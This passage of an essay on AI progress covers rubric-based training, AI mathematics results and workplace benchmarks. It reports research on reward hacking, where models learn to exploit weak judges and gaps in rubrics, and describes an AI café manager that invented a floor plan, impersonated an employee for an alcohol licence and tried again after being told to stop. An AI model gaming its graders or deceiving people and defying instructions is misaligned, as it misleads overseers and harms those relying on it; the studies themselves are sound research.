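A further experiment suggests how much expert work is necessary. The researchers trained models on HealthBench questions with rubrics from different sources and tested them on 1,000 other questions:

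| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones if the model had a reference answer. This is encouraging for small fields, because writing one good answer usually takes less time than writing and weighting a list of criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, worked poorly in the main experiment.

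A serious weakness of the HealthBench results is that Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and the main evaluation. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well in the evaluation. The multiple-choice result is more trustworthy because it relies on an answer key, but it is much smaller.

### Gaming the judge

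In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers during training. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades had no effect on training. A growing gap between the judge's grades and the panel's would suggest that the model was learning to exploit the training judge.

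Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated how many all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent new successes were false. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. But the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

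Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. The model originally scored 21.4%. When trained with the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3% and then lost about a quarter of that gain. With the stronger judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Stopping the weak-judge training at the right time would have preserved most of the benefit.

The difference between the judges looked modest before training. On a fixed set of medical answers that human experts had marked, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on a measure of agreement and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members. The gap became wide once a model had spent hundreds of steps searching for answers that its judge would accept. A laboratory that tests its grader only on ordinary answers could badly overestimate how reliable the grader will be in training.

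*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. As with the faulty checkers in mathematics, the bias causes most of the harm.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges' most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the careless judge did with answer A. They also credited claims that an answer had only implied, and accepted text on the right topic that lacked the specific point. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak judge, but in almost the same proportions. When the experiment trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false new credits under the weak judge still rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel rated the larger models' answers higher.

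### Gaming the rubric

An accurate judge can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking the panel to compare answers from the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model learned to include more, which added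 incorrect claims as well as correct ones.

This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a doctor can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could be misleading or wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics made no difference to the final score. They suggested that writing good pitfall criteria requires knowing the mistakes a model is likely to make.

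The stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. It therefore fixed much of the damage from false credits, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubrics didn't cover.

The size of the decline is uncertain. When the panel compared answers without a rubric, its instructions were to look especially hard for false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have counted against the trained model. Physicians in the OpenEvidence study, by contrast, tended to prefer longer answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall decline was only 0.24 points. The team also trained each version only once, and no physicians compared the answers.

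A later experiment found the same problem with different models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter medical models on rubrics, then had two outside judges compare answers without the rubrics. Averaged over three training runs, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The measured decline was smallest with the judge most similar to the one used in training, so developers should probably test with a judge from a different model family.

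### Repairing the rubrics

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep models from exploiting flaws in rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can rely less on any single loophole. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for defects before training, using answers designed to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how the model writes with and without seeing the rubric, and the two stopped becoming more alike at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

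Ordinary code can check some criteria better than an AI judge can. *Aligning Autoresearch* used simple programs to discourage unnatural sentence lengths and overuse of semicolons, and reports that this brought the text closer to human writing without lowering its rubric score. In customs law, a program could look up every ruling an answer cites and reject the answer if any of them doesn't exist.

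Better models also write better rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) collected 169 tasks where the evidence is insufficient and an honest answer has to admit it. Eleven models wrote rubrics for these tasks, and a strong attacker then tried to earn a higher score with a dishonest answer. It succeeded against 26% of rubrics from the smallest models and still beat 8–15% of those from the most capable. This is a reason to expect rubric training to improve as models do.

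### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are expensive to train. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, to work as an agent in a simulated company. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and an AI judge applied it to the model's final response. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 tasks and held out another 150 for testing.

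*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the trained model completed 11.4 percentage points more of the test tasks. A task counted as complete only if the model met every criterion, so doing well on one could not make up for a serious failure on another. The model also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on benchmarks from outside the simulated company. These gains are better evidence because the 150 test tasks used the same kind of rubric as training, so their grading could miss the same errors.

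The result fits Toner's guess that around a thousand examples might be enough to teach a capable model a new area. But it covers only one model and one kind of office work, and the model was still far from reliable after training improved its success rate. Even the strongest model in the comparison completed only 30.8% of the tasks.

Rubric training can also involve trade-offs. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) examined Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with rubrics. The model had improved on several tests of open-ended writing but become worse at following explicit instructions. The paper favours combining rubrics with automatic checks for any requirement that code can test.

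Developers of large models are using these methods anyway. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. The reports only partly describe the methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' progress came from rubrics.

### What a rubric could do for customs law

Suppose the customs lawyers of a small country wanted to train a model this way. One lawyer writing ten reference answers a day would need 100 working days to write a thousand. That is a lot of work for a small profession, but feasible. A model could turn each answer into a rubric, and the lawyers could review a sample. If a thousand examples really are enough, a lack of experts would delay AI in this field by months or years.

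For the wristband, the rubric might award points if an opinion identifies both possible tariff headings, discusses the product's main function, cites the relevant foreign rulings and states that no local ruling settles the question. Training on such criteria should make a model less likely to overlook a standard argument. A grader that knows little about local law would still miss subtle errors, and the model might learn to earn the points for identifying headings by listing every heading in the tariff.

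A rubric also draws on what its writers already know. Toner notes that AI has most easily gone far beyond people where it could practise against an automatic grader, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. Experts can often recognise a better argument than they would have thought of themselves, so training with rubrics may make a model somewhat better than the experts. Training it further would again require waiting for court rulings.

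## How did mathematics go from weak spot to strength?

In 2024, AI companies still reported scores on grade-school word problems when they released new models. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Research mathematics had seemed a poor subject for AI for much the same reasons that customs law does now. A proof can take an expert hours to check, and many research topics have only a handful of specialists.

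### The olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write complete proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access, and three former medallists had to agree on each score. OpenAI said this was a general reasoning model that it hadn't built for the olympiad. Google DeepMind also scored 35 that year, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

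At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote got full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models and said each scored 42, which is full marks. One was Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

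Olympiad problems are much smaller than research problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said after the 2025 result that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Willison (2025) quotes him answering "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

### First Proof

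First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems, and the organisers didn't grade the answers. OpenAI said that for some of its submissions, a person had picked the best of a few attempts.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves, gave them 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the anonymised proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that, before the test, they tried candidate problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of research problems of similar length.

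Some entrants were single models. Others were harnesses, which are programs that call a public model and organise its work. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic harness, and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch, in October, than in June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the October scores of all five systems:

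| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | Not tested | 4 of 10 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize, which uses Kimi K3 | Not tested | 0 of 10 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

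The rise of two problems is only a rough measure of progress. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The October problems had solutions of up to 12 pages instead of 8, and wrong answers could lose marks. Still, Nature reported in June that the systems fell short of top mathematicians, and four months later the best one solved nine of ten problems.

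The open-weight result also shows that an olympiad score can be a poor guide to research ability. Kimi K3 reportedly solved every olympiad problem in July, but every proof that Humanize submitted in October had major errors.

### The open problems that fell in 2026

First Proof used problems that people had already solved, but from May onwards, AI also solved well-known open problems. Williams (2026) traces the main steps in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

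SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by early August, OpenAI had also released solutions to ten open problems, with proofs written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. The model proved that they can. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on a rival proof, and the origins of OpenAI's proof were disputed. OpenAI denied all the allegations. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that both projects relied on the proof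 assistant Lean, and that Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check hadn't finished.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It had solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it completely solved about 6% of those it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others, though Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

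On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple known ones, lie on a single line. It implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

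This proof was a joint effort. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than First Proof of what AI can do alone, although it is a far greater result.

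Hardly anyone expected it so soon. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but did prove that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. Some people were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's 60% estimate that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

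Many problems remain open. OpenAI released nothing on more than 3,600 of the problems it tried in October. Four of the Millennium problems are also unsolved, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

### Are proofs hard to verify?

When OpenAI announced its 2025 olympiad result, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had developed "new techniques that make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks". He said olympiad proofs were a good challenge because they are pages long and take experts hours to grade. He contrasted them with AIME, an exam whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. If Brown was right about the techniques, the olympiad result would be evidence that training can also improve AI reasoning in law or business strategy.

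Critics objected that proofs are relatively easy to check. A proof is either valid or not, and competent mathematicians nearly always come to agree on which. People can also translate it into a formal language and have a program check it. Training might therefore have taught the model something specific to proofs that doesn't help with work that lacks such a standard.

Both sides have a point, because they compare proofs with different things. A proof is much harder to check than an AIME answer but much easier to check than a ten-year business plan. By Wei's criteria for verifiability, a written proof is objectively right or wrong and can be graded with fairly little noise, but it can't be checked quickly or at scale. Brown's claim is plausible for other work that experts can judge reliably in a few hours. The olympiad result gives little reason to extend it to work whose quality experts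 dispute, and OpenAI's announcement did not explain the techniques used.

The later proofs don't all bear on Brown's claim. Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for people to read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). No team of referees could have checked that version, but Lean could verify the same mathematics quickly. The proof therefore shows what AI can do with an excellent checker. The olympiad and First Proof are better tests of Brown's claim because people graded those proofs.

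First Proof's referees found that the June solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the results they were cited for. This should worry anyone hoping to train models on written arguments, because a hurried grader might well accept such a proof, much as the weak judges in rubric training credited claims that an answer had only implied. Nobody has shown that training caused the pattern.

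The October results also show that the systems did better on correctness than on qualities that are harder to grade. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, yet reviewers gave a third of its solutions negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The same reviewers judged correctness and these other qualities in the same documents, so a shortage of mathematical data can't explain the difference. Verifier's law would predict this difference, but developers may also have cared more about correct proofs than readable ones.

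Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that even with Lean, experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. When OpenAI released its October results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Researchers are also trying to automate how ordinary written proofs are checked. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests one such method against the reports of First Proof's referees.

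### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, working on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts'. He offered odds of 3 to 1, so he would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives more detailed terms, with Litt as the judge. The papers must be in number theory and match the quality of those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and can't receive detailed mathematical guidance.

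Litt set out some of his reasons for caution that July. He thought many of the obstacles that kept AI from doing research mathematics also kept it from doing other jobs, and he listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some of these might be solved soon, or might have been already.

In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces part of his post. He had been gradually moving his timelines forward, but he wrote the post because he had come to think he was "not correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models". He had therefore partly misjudged what models could already do, despite testing them for years. The most impressive evidence came after he changed his mind, with the unit distance result three months later and the Riemann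 proof nine months later.

The Riemann proof would not settle the bet, because Alpöge guided the work and there is no readable paper. OpenAI's October results come closer to settling it. They cost far less than $100,000 each, and Leech and colleagues rated at least three of them "Fields Medal level", a reference to the most famous prize in mathematics. Litt would still have to judge the papers, and AI remains weak at exposition.

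Mathematics was unusually well placed to overcome one of the obstacles on Litt's list, unclear rewards. Lean can conclusively check any argument that someone can formalise, and mathematicians had already written down thousands of open problems for models to attempt. The other obstacles were less specific to mathematics, so if progress on long context and consistency was also essential to the improvement, it should help in other fields too.

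### Why some subfields yielded first

Many of the early successes were in areas such as combinatorics and discrete geometry, where a single good example can settle a question. In 2025, researchers tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36. A counterexample disproved the unit distance conjecture, and some of OpenAI's August results were counterexamples in graph theory.

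AI is well suited to finding examples, partly because a computer can often score a proposed example, so a system can improve it step by step. But examples didn't keep this advantage for long. By October, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so no example could have proved it.

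First Proof's second batch comes closest to a direct comparison of subfields, although it had only one problem from each. One success was in stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems that change under random influences. There, one system found a correct proof by a new route that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on the problem in metric geometry, which studies shapes through distances. On two other problems, at least one system had an approach that might work but needed major repairs.

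Scarce literature explains part of this pattern. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled a published result. The discrete geometry problem was analogous to one its author had already solved in print, and three of the four systems adapted that proof to solve it. Some copied his terms and labels without citing him. One closely related paper may matter more than a large literature, much as Lua's resemblance to Python seemed to help models write Lua.

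Missing formal libraries are a less convincing explanation. These libraries contain the definitions and theorems that a Lean proof can build on, and some branches of mathematics have much better ones than others. But First Proof asked for ordinary written proofs, which don't need them. Alpöge's proof also suggests that AI can fill gaps in the libraries, since its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

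The systems may also have failed because metric geometry can depend on spatial intuition that is hard to put into words, but one problem isn't enough to establish that. In October, at least one system solved each of the ten problems, some of which were in geometry and topology. The evidence doesn't show that AI consistently fails in any subfield.

### Choosing questions and building theories

People chose the questions in almost all of this work. Mathematicians also decide what is worth asking and invent the definitions that make new questions possible. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but they don't propose a concrete way to measure how well AI does it. Unlike the correctness of a proof, the value of a definition may become clear only after other people have used it for years.

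Litt said it was still unclear whether a language model could ask the right question or invent something like the scheme, a concept that reshaped algebraic geometry. He doubted that any part of mathematical research is permanently out of reach for AI, and he conceded that inventing the scheme is a very high bar for people too.

Proving and theory-building overlap. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude may have produced some new theory along with the proof. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why, and Lean can't check the work of turning the proof into ideas they can use elsewhere.

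### What other fields can take from mathematics

The general skills behind these results should partly carry over to other fields. A model that can keep a long argument consistent or adapt a known result to a new case would be useful to a lawyer. For example, it could compare the wristband with foreign rulings on similar products. Olympiad and First Proof solutions also suggest that models can be trained to do work that takes experts hours to assess, provided the experts largely agree on what is right.

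Knowing when to give up would be at least as useful. Because the October test penalised wrong answers, Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. It got only three of the other five right, but a customs lawyer would much rather have an assistant that admits it can't answer than one that writes a confident opinion anyway.

Mathematics also had advantages that many fields can't copy. Most of the relevant results are public. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on events in the outside world, so AI can check it without an experiment, a client or a court. By contrast, nobody can write a program like Lean to determine whether a tribunal will accept an argument.

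Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mid-2025, it was a joke that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. The first half has now happened.

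## Where do AI systems still lag, and are the gaps closing?

Several organisations now test AI on paid work such as freelance design projects, consulting reports and running a café. This work can involve vague requests, scattered information and people who change their minds. AI has improved quickly on most of these tests in the past year, though often from a very low starting point.

AI can lag behind people who do the same work, and it can also lag behind its own performance in fields such as programming. One gap can narrow while the other widens. For example, if AI became somewhat better at running shops and far better at programming, it would be closer to matching a human shopkeeper, but its shopkeeping would be further behind its programming.

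### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a set of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The products include videos, 3D models, reports and architectural plans. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work.

In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained experts compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI passes.

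The best agent at launch in October 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The agents in the July test also had better supporting software than earlier ones, so better models don't account for the whole rise.

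These projects are hard to check mainly because no automatic system can assess so many kinds of file, so people have to grade them by hand. Experts who look at the same work reach the same verdict about 94% of the time. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at work that takes a lot of labor to grade. It is much weaker evidence about work whose results take years to appear, because the RLI excludes projects that need long-term evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also excludes projects that involve talking to the client.

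Success rates vary widely by type of project. At launch, AI succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved missing or unfinished parts. Even at a 41.3% success rate, more than half of deliveries would be unacceptable, so a client would have to inspect every one.

### Office work

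OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including estate agents and financial advisers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience designed the tasks. Wiblin reports that when OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals' work about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

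People judged the original answers, whereas AI models judged the later ones. Wiblin thinks a human panel might be less generous, but points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human work. So the models have clearly improved, but how much is uncertain. The tasks are also well defined and have clear instructions, while a job includes deciding which tasks to do.

AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests work that is closer to a complete job. Experts from firms including Google and McKinsey built four multi-week projects in areas such as product management and corporate strategy. A model has to find the relevant information among nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. It then produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos for 91 tasks.

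Each piece of work gets three kinds of grade. The first is based on a rubric that covers, for example, whether the model found a requirement hidden in the files and reached the right conclusion. For the other two, graders compare the work with another model's, once for quality of analysis and once for presentation. This helps separate good analysis from good formatting.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. Weaker models tended to overlook files or deliver something unusable, while stronger ones more often missed some requirements. The stronger models also had more difficulty when information was scattered, passing about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions but about 40% of those that needed five or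 more files.

The early December ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* uses Elo ratings, a chess system that predicts who will win from the difference between two ratings. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, leads with 1811, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1653. In chess, a player with that lead would win about 71% of the time. This percentage is only a rough guide because the benchmark's ratings also include rubric results, but the gap suggests considerable progress within two months. Newer models probably also complete more than 3% of the tasks.

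No human professional has a rating on AA-Briefcase's scale, so the ratings don't measure how close AI is to professional performance. Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval has the same limitation, because it compares models only with each other. AA-Briefcase also starts each task afresh, so a model never has to build its week-four presentation on its own mistakes from week one, as an employee would.

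The best model on AA-Briefcase is not the best on the RLI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on the RLI's freelance projects, but it ranks slightly below Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase. Messy work evidently takes more than one skill, so it is risky to predict performance in an untested field from either score.

### Running a business

The tests that most resemble running a real business give AI the most freedom and have the least informative grades. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Its score is the money it ends up with, so a computer can grade it. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

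The best strategy is specific to the simulation. A player can talk suppliers into almost giving their stock away, then sell only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Models do badly partly because they don't stop to work out how to win. Some newer models also score lower because their developers trained them to behave more ethically and the game rewards ruthlessness, so a lower score may indicate a better employee.

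AI Village is a project in which models organise things in the real world. They have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. In earlier years, the models lost track of what they were doing and people had to intervene. Now they get more done but spend too long planning. Because the project's goals and models keep changing, its results can't establish a trend.

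The company Andon Labs has gone further and put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were open in July 2026, when Wiblin described them:

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Time in operation | About two months | About three months |
| Bank balance at opening | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Bank balance in July | $2,000 | $64,000 |
| What the AI did well | Arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas | Handled most daily operations |
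| What it did badly | Missed food orders, bought 120 eggs with no way to cook them | Gave almost no thought to long-term strategy |

The café's AI manager also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. These failures are more serious than a surplus of eggs, but they don't show up in the bank balance.

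A bank balance is objective, but it is a poor measure of how well a business is managed. High rent caused most of the shop's losses, and most new cafés run by people close within a few years. Without a similar human-run business for comparison, nobody can say how much a competent person would have lost. Wiblin says AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" on messy tasks in general, but for shops and cafés that impression is based on two cases.

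### Turning a gap into a lag

Percentages, ratings and dollars can't be compared directly. Time horizons can, at least in principle, because they express ability in every field as the length of a task for a skilled person. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. METR assumed that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task:

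p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's software tests, β is about 0.6, so a model succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks about one-fifth as long as its horizon.

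METR found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter, but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing.

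A simple formula converts a difference in horizons into a lag:

lag = log₂(h₁/h₂) × T

The lag between two fields is T × log₂(h₁/h₂), where h₁ is the longer horizon, h₂ is the shorter one, and T is the doubling time. The logarithm gives the number of doublings that separate the fields. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than the other, they are log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings apart. With a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 23 months, close to METR's own estimate that computer use was about two years behind. With the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's self-driving, the same gap would take over nine years to close.

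When two fields grow at different rates, the result depends on which field's doubling time is used for T. The leading field's doubling time gives how long ago AI had the lagging field's current horizon in the leading field. The lagging field's doubling time gives how long it will take to reach the leading field's current horizon, though the leading field will have advanced further by then.

Suppose the leading field doubles every four months and the other field starts with a horizon 50 times shorter. The ratio between the horizons then depends on how fast the lagging field grows:

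| Doubling time of the lagging field | Ratio now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4 months | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 months | 50 | 264 | 1,393 |

Even a lagging field whose horizon doubles every three months needs more than five and a half years to catch up fully. If the doubling time is 20 months, the field's horizon still grows by about half each year, but its lag increases from 23 months to 42 in two years.

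In 2025, computer use resembled the middle row and self-driving resembled the bottom row. METR cautioned that it had too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. The formula can also miss sudden improvements. If one weakness causes most of the failures, fixing it could remove much of the lag at once. For example, the OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

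### Applying the formula in 2026

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between freelance projects and software. If every RLI project took the median time of 11.5 hours and β were 0.6, a success rate of 2.5% would correspond to a horizon of about ten minutes, and 41.3% to nearly eight hours. The horizon would have doubled 5.5 times in just over a year, or about once every ten weeks. By this estimate, AI's performance on freelance projects has been catching up with its performance in software.

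The estimate is only weak evidence. METR warns that such conversions can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical task length, and here the horizon is ten minutes while the typical task takes 11.5 hours. The conversion also assumes that longer projects are harder for AI, but success on the RLI has depended heavily on the kind of product. In one benchmark of freelance programming, a job's price had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

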